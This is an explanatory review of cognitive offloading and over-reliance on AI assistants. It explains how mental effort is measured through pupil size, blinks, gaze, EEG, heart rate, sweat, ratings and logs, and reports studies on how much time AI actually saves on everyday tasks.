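# Cognitive offloading and over-reliance on AI assistants, and how they are measured

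## What cognitive offloading and over-reliance mean

Cognitive offloading is the use of "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" so that the task demands less thought. This standard definition comes from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), which gives the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture instead of rotating it mentally, and setting a phone alert for an appointment instead of having to remember it. Writing a note, using a calculator and asking an AI assistant are also ways to offload mental work.

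AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have extended cognitive offloading to drafting, programming and weighing evidence. They run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer almost any typed request. Their use in offices, schools and hospitals has raised worries that people will accept wrong answers and that they will lose the ability to do the work themselves, or never gain it. Offloading a task does not necessarily lead to either outcome.

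### Offloading as a choice

Using an aid has its own costs. A shopping list takes time to write, and an assistant needs a request from the user, who then has to read the reply. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, follow Risko and Gilbert in treating the decision as a comparison: people should hand a task over when doing it themselves would cost more than using the aid. If *T* is time, *E* the burden of effort, *p* the chance of an error and *L* the loss an error brings, all in the same unit, then offloading pays when

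$$T_{self} + E_{self} + p_{self}L > T_{aid} + E_{aid} + p_{aid}L$$

Suppose a tenant wants to know how much notice her lease requires. Reading the lease takes her 12 minutes, and she would give up another 6 minutes to avoid the effort. She has a 5% chance of misreading it, and a mistake would take 100 minutes to fix, so the risk of error adds 5 minutes on average. Asking an assistant takes 3 minutes and very little effort. She believes the assistant misreads leases 4% of the time, but it actually misreads leases like hers 30% of the time.

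| What the tenant does | Time | Effort | Expected loss from error | Total, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the lease herself | 12 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Asks the assistant, if it is wrong 4% of the time | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Asks the assistant, if it is wrong 30% of the time | 3 | 1 | 30 | 34 |
| Asks the assistant and checks the clause, which cuts errors from 30% to 5% | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |

She believes asking saves 15 minutes, but it actually takes her 11 minutes longer, because the aid's error rate is above the break-even rate of 19%. Her best option is to ask and then check the answer. But checking takes 9 extra minutes, and she thinks errors lose her only 4 minutes on average, so she sees no reason to check. A wrong belief about the aid therefore leads to poor decisions about both whether to use it and whether to verify its answers.

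People make roughly this trade-off, but they favour the aid. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers can calculate the best choice for each participant. Participants drag numbered circles off a screen in order and have to remember to drag certain circles to a different edge. They can rely on memory for 10 points per correct circle, or set reminders for fewer points. Someone who gets 55% right from memory and 100% with reminders earns an average of 5.5 points per circle from memory, so they should refuse reminders at 5 points and use them at 6. Participants consistently choose reminders more often than they should to maximise their points.

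The bias toward reminders comes partly from people's tendency to underrate their memory. When experimenters raised their confidence with easy practice rounds and encouraging feedback, people set fewer reminders, although their memory was no better. The bias also comes partly from a dislike of effort, since paying people for good scores reduced the bias without removing it. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (Gilbert, 2024) models that effort as an opportunity cost. In this model, anything a person holds in memory takes up room that something else could use, while setting a reminder takes one small movement and the external store never fills up.

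If people's beliefs about their memory drive their choice to offload, correcting those beliefs should improve the choice. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) had people predict their own recall on five practice trials and then told them how they had done. Their later predictions became more accurate and their choices about reminders came closer to optimal, in experiments with 164 and 416 participants. Making predictions without feedback did not help. An earlier experiment with nine such trials had improved people's predictions but not their choices, so more accurate predictions do not always lead to better choices. The newer study used a more sensitive task and paid a bonus for high scores, which may explain the difference.

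The reminders in these experiments were 90 to 100% accurate, so participants mainly had to estimate how good their own memory was. A person using an AI assistant also has to estimate how accurate the assistant is.

### Over-reliance and deskilling

Over-reliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, or using the assistant when one would have done better alone. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Rejc (2026) defines related terms in *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*. Under-reliance is failing to follow correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement. It produces errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the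 system did not prompt them.

Offloading often happens without over-reliance. For example, a cook asks an assistant to convert 3.5 ounces to grams, gets the correct answer of 99, and weighs out the flour after doing almost no thinking.

People can also over-rely on an assistant while putting in a lot of effort. For example, an accountant reads an assistant's long argument that a client may deduct an expense, but the argument gets the tax rule wrong. The accountant spends half an hour following each step, finds the argument consistent and files the return. Looking up the rule may have taken less work. A measure of effort alone therefore cannot establish over-reliance or rule it out.

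By this definition, a person can over-rely on an assistant even when following it is sensible. Suppose someone answers 80 of 100 questions correctly alone, but always follows an assistant that answers 98 correctly. That person accepts two wrong answers but would make many more mistakes by ignoring the assistant. Researchers who report an over-reliance score therefore need to specify whether it measures accepted errors or the quality of the person's overall policy.

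Deskilling is the decline of a skill through lack of practice. It differs from never acquiring the skill, and studies of satellite navigation include examples of both. Helen Pearson's 2025 feature in Nature describes a driving-simulator experiment in which people who had followed GPS along a route did not learn it, and were later as bad at driving it from memory as people who had never travelled it. A later study reported that spatial memory deteriorated faster in people who used GPS extensively than in lighter users. That looks more like deskilling, although heavy and light users may differ in other ways.

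### Complacent operators and the Google effect

Gilbert and colleagues trace the fear that external tools weaken the mind back to Socrates. Systematic evidence on over-reliance came much later, much of it from people monitoring automated systems in aviation and other fields. Researchers in the 1990s used "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention. For example, an operator who has to steer by hand while a computer monitors the engine gauges will mostly attend to the steering. Experts showed complacency as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected team decisions.

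Because that review's explanation centred on attention, it was natural to ask where operators looked. In later experiments with automated decision aids, some people followed a faulty aid because they never looked at the readings that would have shown it was wrong. Others looked at the readings but discounted them or did not take them in. A record of gaze can therefore show that someone skipped the readings, but it is weaker proof that someone who looked at them thought about them.

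The second strand of history concerns memory. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reports four experiments on what people remember when they expect a computer to keep the information. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would save the statements recalled them less well than those who believed it would erase them. Participants also often remembered which folder a statement was saved in better than the statement itself. The results fitted Wegner's 1980s theory of transactive memory, which says that couples and colleagues share the work of remembering. Popular accounts of the "Google effect" went further, claiming that the internet was weakening human memory.

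The replication record is mixed, so it helps to consider the experiments separately. The first of the four tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet, not how well people recall information. It measured how slowly participants named the ink colour of words such as "Google" after the questions. Camerer and colleagues repeated it in 2018 with 234 participants and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected to parts of the design, including outdated computer words and too much repetition. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, changed the design to meet those objections and again found no evidence of an effect. The data from 89 participants were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

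The recall finding has held up better. *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) found the difference when people perceived the saving process as reliable. This fits the cost-benefit account, which predicts that people will make less effort to remember something only if they trust the store. Saving also had a benefit in another experiment that Nature describes, where students who saved one file of words were better at memorising the words in the next. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled the wider literature and found that people who know more are less susceptible to these effects. So there is decent evidence that people store less of what they expect to look up, but the researchers whom Nature interviewed saw no convincing evidence of a broader decline in memory.

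### What a generative assistant changes

A calculator does the arithmetic, but the person still decides what to calculate. A search engine returns pages that the reader has to open, compare and summarise. A generative assistant can return a finished answer with reasons, whether the task is a tax question, a school essay or a piece of code. People can therefore now offload the judgement they previously relied on to check a tool's output.

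An AI assistant is also harder to judge accurately than a simpler aid. Yu and colleagues point out that language models have broader and more variable capabilities than calculators or search engines. People have an imperfect sense of how hard they are finding a task and whether they are on track, but they can't observe a model's workings in a comparable way. An alarm clock that worked yesterday will probably work today, but an assistant that explained one contract correctly may misread the next, and the wrong explanation can be just as fluent as the right one.

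People can also offload more or less of a task to such a tool. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) imagine a student with a mathematics problem who might let the AI submit the answer, review its solution before submitting it, ask for an explanation, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. All four count as using AI, but they leave the student with very different amounts of work. Comparing "AI users" with "non-users" can hide that difference.

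### Effort as a cost and effort as practice

One view is that these worries miss the purpose of a tool, which is to save effort. Gilbert and colleagues argue that fears about cognitive technology are overstated because people who hold them predict long-term harm from short-term evidence and leave out the harm of going without the technology. In one of their experiments, people forgot about 45% of what they intended to do when they relied on memory and about 5% when they had reminders. An older adult who refuses reminders because of "use it or lose it" gives up a large, certain benefit for a speculative one. Offloading also frees limited mental capacity for other things.

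Cash and colleagues take the opposing view. They argue that because people acquire skills through practice, handing the practice to an AI will almost certainly get in the way of learning them, and that existing skills need practice too. Zana Buçinca, who studies the design of human–AI interaction, told Time (2026) that employers who expect staff to supervise AI assume those staff have the expertise to tell when it is wrong, and that expertise comes from effortful engagement with the work.

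Cash and colleagues expect basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, to hold up better under offloading than skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft. They reason that decades of attempts to train these abilities have produced gains mostly on the trained task, which suggests that the abilities are hard to change in either direction. Schooling does seem to change them modestly, so the researchers leave open what years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

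Much of the disagreement depends on what the effort was for. A phone reminder for a dentist appointment takes away nothing of value, because remembering the appointment was never meant to train memory. A pupil who offloads an algebra exercise loses the practice that the exercise was meant to provide. Most professional work lies in between. A report or diagnosis has value in itself, and producing it also maintains the skill that someone will need when the assistant is wrong or unavailable. The cost-benefit inequality omits this future value because it covers only the current task.

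Studies of people working with AI assistants therefore bear on four separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Does effort fall? This takes a comparison of the same kind of task with and without the assistant, using people's own ratings or signals from the body.
2. Do people accept wrong output? Here the researcher has to know which of the assistant's answers are wrong, and has to see what people do with them.
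3. Do people learn less? The evidence has to come from a test without the assistant, and from a comparison group that learned the same material unaided.
4. Does existing skill decline? That takes people who already had the skill, with a measure of their unassisted performance before they began to use the assistant and another one afterwards.

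## How mental effort and attention are measured

Researchers can only measure mental effort indirectly. They record bodily signals that tend to change when people think hard, ask people how hard they worked, or infer effort from what people did. All of these measures also change for reasons other than effort, and using an AI assistant introduces several of them. For example, the assistant changes the text on the screen and replaces some of the user's typing with reading.

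### Pupil size

Two muscles in the iris control pupil size: the sphincter, which circles the pupil and narrows it, and the dilator, whose fibres run outward like spokes and widen it. In *Pupillometry*, Mathôt (2018) traces the link between pupil size and thinking to the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem that is especially active when a person is alert or aroused. Its activity enlarges the pupil by stimulating the dilator through the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, and by inhibiting the pathway that drives the sphincter.

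Psychologists began using pupil size to measure mental effort in the 1960s. Hess and Polt had people multiply in their heads and found that their pupils were larger for problems like 16 × 23 than for ones like 7 × 8. Kahneman and Beatty read people between three and seven digits to remember, and their pupils were larger for seven digits than for three. Light cannot explain that result, because what people saw did not change.

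Marquart and de Winter (2015), in *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*, report that hard thinking widens the pupil by up to 0.5 mm, whereas changes in lighting can alter its size by about 6 mm. Glancing from a dark code editor to a white chat window may therefore change pupil size more than a mental task would.

In their own experiment, thirty people multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. A double X replaced the numbers whenever they were off the screen, to keep the screen's brightness nearly constant. The pupil figures below are from nine seconds after the second number disappeared. The ratings are from the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 100.

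| Difficulty | Pupil diameter, mm | Change from baseline, mm | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.68 | −0.19 | 21 |
| Medium | 3.78 | −0.14 | 31 |
| Hard | 4.11 | +0.14 | 49 |

The negative values mean that the pupil was smaller than just before the numbers appeared, when participants were waiting for them, and not that effort was negative.

Colour, movement on the screen and eye movements change pupil size as well as brightness does, as Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022) warn in *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, and pressing a key widens the pupil slightly. The camera's angle also affects the measurement. In *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data*, Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018) describe a set-up in which looking down made the pupil appear 10% larger, about as much as the largest real change Kahneman and Beatty saw. With that camera, reading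 an assistant's panel at the bottom of the screen would have looked like extra effort.

Pupil size is not a practical measure of effort in some tasks. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) describes a plan to record pupils during a video game, which the researchers dropped because explosions and moving backgrounds swamped the signal. Pupils also dilated 0.5 to 2 seconds after the cause of the effort, too late to tell which of the many objects players looked at was responsible. The researchers thought the method would work better for document review under controlled lighting. Even then, measurements in millimetres from two laboratories may not be comparable, since *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition* reports that the lighting level changed the size of the effort response.

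Excitement and anxiety widen the pupil, as mental effort does. Kahneman argued that anxiety could not explain his results, because it should peak before and after a failure. *Is Attention Really Effort?* reports that in the studies he cited, pupils were largest during the task, and larger when people succeeded than when they failed. Anxiety is therefore an unlikely explanation for those results, but it could still widen the pupils of a student writing an essay while wearing electrodes.

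When a person's pupils are larger on a harder task, the cause could be the task's demand or the effort the person puts in. In *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, van der Wel and van Steenbergen (2018) say the best evidence for effort comes from comparing one person's attempts at the same task. In one task, people had to look away from a target as soon as it appeared. They did so faster on trials where their pupils had widened more beforehand. The demand was the same on every trial, so the difference in speed probably came from how well they had prepared.

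The same review reports that when people had to remember more digits than they could hold, their pupils stopped dilating and then shrank, after about nine digits in one study and 13 in another. A small pupil can therefore mean that a task is easy or that the person has given up on it. Comparisons between people are even harder to interpret. More intelligent people's pupils dilated less during arithmetic in one study, but more while solving analogies in another.

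### Subtracting a baseline

Pupils differ in size from person to person and drift during a session, so researchers usually report the change from a baseline period:

$$\Delta P = P_{task} - P_{baseline}$$

Others divide by the baseline or report a percentage change, as *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload in Users* (2025) does for people wearing a robotic suit on their legs. Mathôt and colleagues recommend subtraction because division magnifies recording errors. Suppose a pupil grows from 4.0 to 4.2 mm, but a blink makes the eye tracker record the baseline as 0.5 mm. Subtraction then gives a rise of 3.7 mm instead of 0.2 mm, while division gives a rise of 740% instead of 5%, equivalent to a 4 mm pupil growing by about 30 mm. Both results are wrong, but the second distorts an average far more. The analysis software *PupEyes* subtracts by default.

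What people do during the baseline also affects the result. Suppose a participant's pupils average 3.7 mm when she sits still and 4.1 mm when she copies out a text on the keyboard. If they average 3.9 mm while she writes a paragraph with an assistant and 4.0 mm while she writes one alone, her pupils are wider during both writing tasks than when she sits still, but narrower than when she copies.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
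|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter during the task, mm | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Change from rest (3.7 mm) | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Change from typing (4.1 mm) | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The same pupil size during writing with the assistant counts as an increase from a resting baseline and a decrease from a typing baseline. If a study reports that pupils "shrank" with AI, they may only have widened less than they did during typing, which involves many key presses. The difference between the two conditions is 0.1 mm with either baseline, because a shared baseline cancels out.

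An error in the baseline no longer cancels out if each condition has its own baseline. Suppose a participant writes alone first and is still tense when the second baseline begins, so her resting pupil measures 3.9 mm instead of 3.7 mm. Her measured change with the assistant falls from +0.2 mm to zero, and the gap between the conditions triples from 0.1 mm to 0.3 mm. A bright waiting page has the opposite effect because it shrinks the pupil during the baseline, which makes the task that follows look more effortful.

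Comparing a task with rest is weak evidence of mental effort, because the two can differ in other ways. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), 47 people had larger pupils while rotating falling blocks in a game than while resting, but playing also changed what they saw and how much they moved their hands. Their pupils grew with the difficulty level within the game, which is stronger evidence, although harder levels were faster and may have required faster key presses.

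### Blinks

Each blink briefly interrupts vision, so people tend to blink less when they need to keep looking. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people blinked less while reading and less still when work on a screen became more demanding. But in physical and auditory tasks, blink rate rises with load. A programmer whose rate rises from 10 to 14 blinks a minute may be doing less close reading or working harder on a plan in her head.

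Researchers have to predict the direction of a change in blink rate beforehand, because they could explain either direction afterwards. Burelli and colleagues expected programmers to blink less when working without AI, because the programmers would have to study diagrams and build the code themselves. However, they described the direction as uncertain in the caption to their list of predictions. It is also reasonable to predict fewer blinks with AI, since an assistant produces a lot of text to read.

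Experiments with simpler tasks do not settle what blink rate shows about mental effort. Blink rate did not distinguish easy from hard sums in Marquart and de Winter's experiment, but they had asked participants to blink as little as possible, which could have hidden an effect. In *An experiment to explore the sensitivity of measuring mental effort*, 48 people played a version of Tetris. Pupil size followed the game's difficulty, but the blink results were inconclusive because the eye tracker could not detect blinks accurately.

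Blinks are hard to detect reliably because many trackers infer them from gaps in the signal. Burelli and colleagues counted gaps of 200 to 400 milliseconds as blinks, which is 30 to 60 missing samples at their tracker's rate of 150 per second. A quick glance down at the keyboard could leave a similar gap, and people glance down more when they type more. Tiredness can also raise blink rate, so the order of the tasks matters. *The confounding effects of eye blinking on pupillometry, and their remedy* (Yoo, Ahn and Lee, 2021) shows that each blink makes the pupil constrict and dilate, so average pupil size can differ between two conditions with different blink rates even when effort is the same.

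### Where people look

The eyes move in jumps called saccades, about three a second. The pauses between them are called fixations. To find out what people attend to, researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as a claim, an assistant's verdict on it, and the evidence. For each area, they count the fixations, add up their durations, and record the time to first fixation, which is how long a person takes to first look there.

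Suppose a fact-checker first looks at the assistant's verdict after 0.6 seconds and at the evidence after 8 seconds, then spends 12 seconds on the evidence. She saw the verdict before she could form her own view, so it could have swayed her. But people often start at the top of a page, so she may have read the verdict first because of where it was placed. Swapping the panels for half the participants would show whether placement explains the order. People also fixate more often on long passages than on short ones, so it is fairer to compare looking time per word than total time.

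Longer fixations usually indicate harder processing at that spot, and more saccades indicate searching or rereading. These eye-movement measures can change while measures of effort do not. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, analysed data from 34 people who read news articles with no notice about AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The one-line notice led to more fixation time and more saccades, but workload ratings and pupil size showed no significant differences. Readers may have scanned the articles more without finding them harder, or the effort measures may have missed a small change. Everyone read the articles without a notice first, so comparisons with those articles cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of order. Comparing the one-line and detailed notices avoids this problem.

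The experiments with faulty decision aids showed that people can look at something without checking it. Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Gaze to Guidance* that the same gaze pattern may reflect confusion, verification, curiosity, familiarity or planning. During her 12 seconds on the evidence, the fact-checker could have been carefully comparing dates or looking for any phrase that agreed with the verdict. Repeated glances between the claim and the relevant sentence would make a comparison more likely. Asking her afterwards what the evidence contained, or testing whether she rejects a false verdict, would be a better way to tell whether she had checked it.

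### Brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the recording into frequency bands, including theta, at 4 to 8 cycles a second, and alpha, at 8 to 12. Theta at the front of the head tends to rise when a task becomes more demanding, while alpha over the parietal area, towards the back, tends to fall. The theta/alpha ratio combines the two:

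$$\frac{\theta}{\alpha} = \frac{\text{theta power at the front}}{\text{alpha power towards the back}}$$

If theta falls from 6 to 5 units and alpha rises from 4 to 5, the theta/alpha ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.0, which looks like a lighter workload. The ratio would also drop to 1.0 if theta stayed at 6 and alpha rose to 6. Alpha rises when people close their eyes or grow drowsy, so a study should report theta and alpha separately. The two do not always change together; *Pupillometry and Brain Dynamics for Cognitive Load in Working Memory* (Farrukh, Pradeep and colleagues, 2026) cites a digit-recall experiment in which frontal theta and pupil size changed with the load while alpha followed a different pattern.

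The EEG ratio depends on the electrodes and on how researchers process the signal, so there is no standard size for the change. Comparisons make most sense within one person using one headset. Eye movements and muscle tension also produce voltages, which software only partly removes. If people type less with an assistant, the remaining noise will differ between sessions with and without the assistant.

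In a memory experiment that van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe, a computer could tell high mental workload from low with up to 75% accuracy from pupil data alone and 80% from EEG. Farrukh and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy in sorting EEG recordings by whether people were remembering 5, 9 or 13 digits, but warn that information may have leaked into the test. A leak seems likely because recordings with more digits lasted longer and the researchers padded the shorter ones to equal length, so the model could have used the amount of padding to identify the number of digits. On the simpler question of whether someone was memorising digits or just listening, their best EEG model was right 57% of the time.

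### Heartbeat and sweat

A healthy heart does not beat like a metronome. The gaps between beats vary, partly under the control of the parasympathetic nervous system, which dominates at rest. Mental effort tends to reduce that control and make the gaps more even. A common measure of the variation is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(RR_{i+1} - RR_i\right)^2}$$

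Here each *RR* is the time between two heartbeats in milliseconds, and *N* is the number of such intervals. Intervals of 800, 830, 790 and 820 differ by 30, 40 and 30, which gives an RMSSD of about 34 milliseconds. Intervals of 800, 810, 795 and 805 give about 12. RMSSD would be expected to drop like this when a person starts concentrating. A real recording contains many more beats, but one error can still badly distort the result. If the sensor misses a beat in the first series and merges the last two intervals into one of 1,610, RMSSD rises from 34 to 552.

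Some researchers also report the LF/HF ratio, which compares slow and fast variation in the heart's rhythm and tends to rise with effort. Breathing, posture and movement affect both this ratio and RMSSD. Burelli and colleagues expected higher RMSSD when programmers had AI help, but noted that the size and direction of the response can vary between populations.

Skin conductance rises when people sweat, because damp skin conducts electricity better. The sympathetic nervous system controls the sweat glands. Researchers separate the slowly changing level of conductance from the brief peaks that follow surprise or stress. The two can move in opposite directions when someone uses an assistant. Burelli and colleagues predicted a lower level with AI but made no prediction about the number of peaks, because discovering that the assistant's code is wrong can cause a peak. Heat and exercise also make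 people sweat. Since the signal reflects arousal in general, a user annoyed by a useless answer may have higher skin conductance while thinking less.

### Ratings, second tasks and logs

The most common way to measure workload is to ask. The NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s, has people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after a task. In the original version, people also say which item in each of the 15 possible pairs mattered more. If *r* is the rating on an item and *w* the number of times a person chose that item, the score is

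$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Many studies skip the pairwise comparisons and simply average the ratings. Marquart and de Winter averaged six ratings from 0 to 100. Burelli and colleagues used scales from 0 to 20, and Prajod and colleagues added up three ratings for a total out of 30. Scores from different versions are not comparable.

The total can also fall when effort does not. If an assistant makes people less frustrated and more satisfied with their performance, each by 30 points out of 100, but leaves mental demand and effort unchanged, the average falls by 10 points. To study offloading, it is therefore better to look at the mental demand and effort items separately.

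On the Paas scale, which comes from education research, people rate only how much mental effort they put in, usually from 1 to 9. *Cognitive load working memory and pupil size*, a page by the eye-tracker maker SR Research, notes that researchers compare such ratings with performance. A rating of 3 from someone who got nine out of ten questions right suggests an easy task, while the same rating from someone who got four right may mean they didn't try.

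Ratings are easy to collect, and in the arithmetic experiment they separated hard sums from easy ones about as clearly as pupil size did. But people give them from memory after the task, and a single number covers many minutes. People also know whether they had an assistant, so if they expect AI to make work easier, their ratings may reflect that expectation.

Researchers can measure mental effort without self-report by adding a second task. For example, a person writes an essay and presses a key whenever she hears a tone. If she takes 350 milliseconds to respond when the tones are her only task, 520 while writing without an assistant and 430 while writing with one, the assistant seems to leave her more spare capacity. However, responding to the tones also takes effort, which may lead her to delegate more of the essay than she normally would. She may also favour one task over the other.

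Computer logs record behaviour without adding to the person's work. They can show how long a task took, how many prompts someone wrote, whether the prompts asked for an answer or an explanation, and how much of the reply they pasted in unchanged. Logs are the most direct evidence of what people handed over to the assistant, but they don't record thinking. In a forty-second gap between a reply and the next keystroke, someone could be reading carefully or looking at a phone. Counts of accepted suggestions also leave out the time spent checking them. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues that Burelli and colleagues cite, programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions.

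### What a lower reading can mean

Suppose pupils are smaller and the theta/alpha ratio is lower when people use an assistant. Offloading would produce that pattern, but so would other things, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often those other things happen. Imagine that half of a study's participants offload their thinking. A lower reading appears in 70% of those who do and, for unrelated reasons, in 40% of those who don't. For a participant with a lower reading, the probability of offloading is

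$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.64$$

The reading raises the probability only from 50% to 64%. If a better design cut the false-alarm rate from 40% to 10%, the same reading would raise it to 88%. Most of the work in designing such a study goes into removing false alarms.

| Possible cause of a lower reading | How it arises | What helps to test it |
|---|---|---|
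| Offloading | The assistant does part of the thinking | Logs showing that readings fall most when people delegate most |
| Boredom or giving up | People stop trying | Quality of the work, ratings of interest, signs of idling |
| Fluency | Practice or smooth prose makes the work easier | Varying the order of conditions and the difficulty of the text |
| A different screen | A chat window changes the light or where people look | The same layout and brightness in both conditions |
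| A different activity | Reading replaces typing | Comparing reading with reading, and typing with typing |

Practice reduces mental effort, and this is easy to mistake for offloading. *Is Attention Really Effort?* describes experiments in which pupil dilation shrank with practice although the task stayed as hard as before. Someone who does a task unaided and then a similar one with AI may find the second easier just because of practice. To account for this, Burelli and colleagues had each participant do one programming task with ChatGPT and one without, and varied the order of both the tasks and the conditions. Comparing each person with themselves also helps because pupils and brain waves differ so much between people. This design does not remove carry-over, such as when someone who has just used ChatGPT copies its style of solution in the next task.

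They also kept the screens similar, with the code editor on the left half in both conditions and either the chat or an ordinary web page on the right. This controls for layout better than removing the chat window would, though a chat still fills with new text as the user works.

Controlling the activity is harder, because an assistant is supposed to change what people do. Researchers can add a third group that receives a draft written by a person. If readings fall equally in both groups with a draft, the cause is having a draft rather than AI in particular. Researchers can also include an easy and a hard version of the task. If a signal does not rise from the easy version to the hard one in the same room with the same equipment, the lack of a change with an assistant means little.

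Recording many signals increases the chance of a false positive. Burelli and colleagues analysed ten measures. If an assistant has no effect on any measure, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of producing at least one false positive. Researchers who can also choose the direction of each effect after seeing the results are more likely to report a false finding.

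Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose analyses after seeing the data, because they file their predictions and planned analyses before collecting it. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan at that stage, and a journal or conference accepts it in principle whatever the results. Burelli and colleagues received this kind of acceptance but later changed which eye-tracking measures they used and their statistical model. They listed the changes in an appendix, so readers can give less weight to the parts that were not in the plan.

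Corrections for multiple tests deal with the arithmetic. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, so Marquart and de Winter, who compared three pairs of difficulty levels, required *p* below 0.0167 instead of 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the *p* values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

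where *m* is the number of tests. It then accepts that result and all those with smaller *p* values. With *p* values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three results pass. Bonferroni would accept only the first. In exchange, the method allows up to 5% of the accepted results to be false on average.

How tests are grouped for correction also affects the risk of false positives. Burelli and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately to brain, heart, skin and gaze measures. If none of these measures changed and the four groups were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would still be about 19% for each type of effect tested.

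A long recording can also make a small study look large. Burelli and colleagues cut their recordings into 60-second windows, each starting 12 seconds after the last, so a full 20-minute task yields 96 windows per person. Neighbouring windows share 48 seconds of data, so they are far from independent. The statistical model allowed each participant to have a different average level, which deals with part of the problem, but it did not account for the overlap between windows or for participants reacting differently to the assistant. These omissions tend to make *p* values too small, and neither preregistration nor a correction for multiple tests fixes that.

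## Everyday tasks: less felt effort without less time

To test directly whether an assistant saves effort, Yu and colleagues gave 1,237 US adults ordinary tasks, timed them and asked how hard they had worked. The preregistered study, published in May 2026, used 24 small tasks of the kind people give to chatbots, such as explaining how to boil an egg, finding spelling mistakes and summarising an article. Half were easy and half were harder versions of the same tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists instead of one.

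### Predicted and actual times

One group of 401 people read the tasks and predicted how long each would take them alone and with help. For some, the help was AI, and for others it was another participant, described as highly intelligent. A second group of 836 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work either alone or with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window on the task page. About 68 people did each task in each condition, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

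The researchers had one group predict and another perform the tasks because predicting and performing interfere with each other. Someone who has just estimated how long it takes to name ten medallists has probably started thinking of names. But with separate groups, the study can only compare averages, so it can show that people in general expect too much of AI but not which individuals misjudged their own times. The separation was also incomplete because some people took part in both groups.

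| Average per task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Time people expected AI to save | 68.5 |
| Time people expected a highly intelligent helper to save | 17.1 |
| Actual time with AI, compared with the prediction | 57.8 longer |
| Actual time alone, compared with the prediction | 2.5 shorter |

People were right on average about how long they would take alone, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted. These figures imply that AI saved about 8 seconds a task (68.5 − 57.8 − 2.5), too little to distinguish from zero. AI saved about 26 seconds on the hard tasks and made no significant difference to the easy ones. People had expected it to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, but it significantly sped up only three: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text.

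*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger project by the same team with three preregistered studies and 2,691 people in total, reports a similar gap. In one study, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which just missed statistical significance. AI may therefore save a little time on average, but far less than people expected. On easy tasks, people took longer with AI (70 seconds) than without it (60 seconds). The two papers use much the same tasks and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another team would be.

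### Where the time went

GPT-4o replied in about 3 seconds, so participants spent nearly all the time writing prompts and reading and using the replies. In the first study, these two activities took about equally long overall. In the larger project, prompting took 48.7 seconds and reading and using the reply took 37.6 seconds, even though 41% of the prompts were copies of the task instructions. The split is rough because the prompting time seems to have been measured from when the chat opened, and so includes time spent reading the task.

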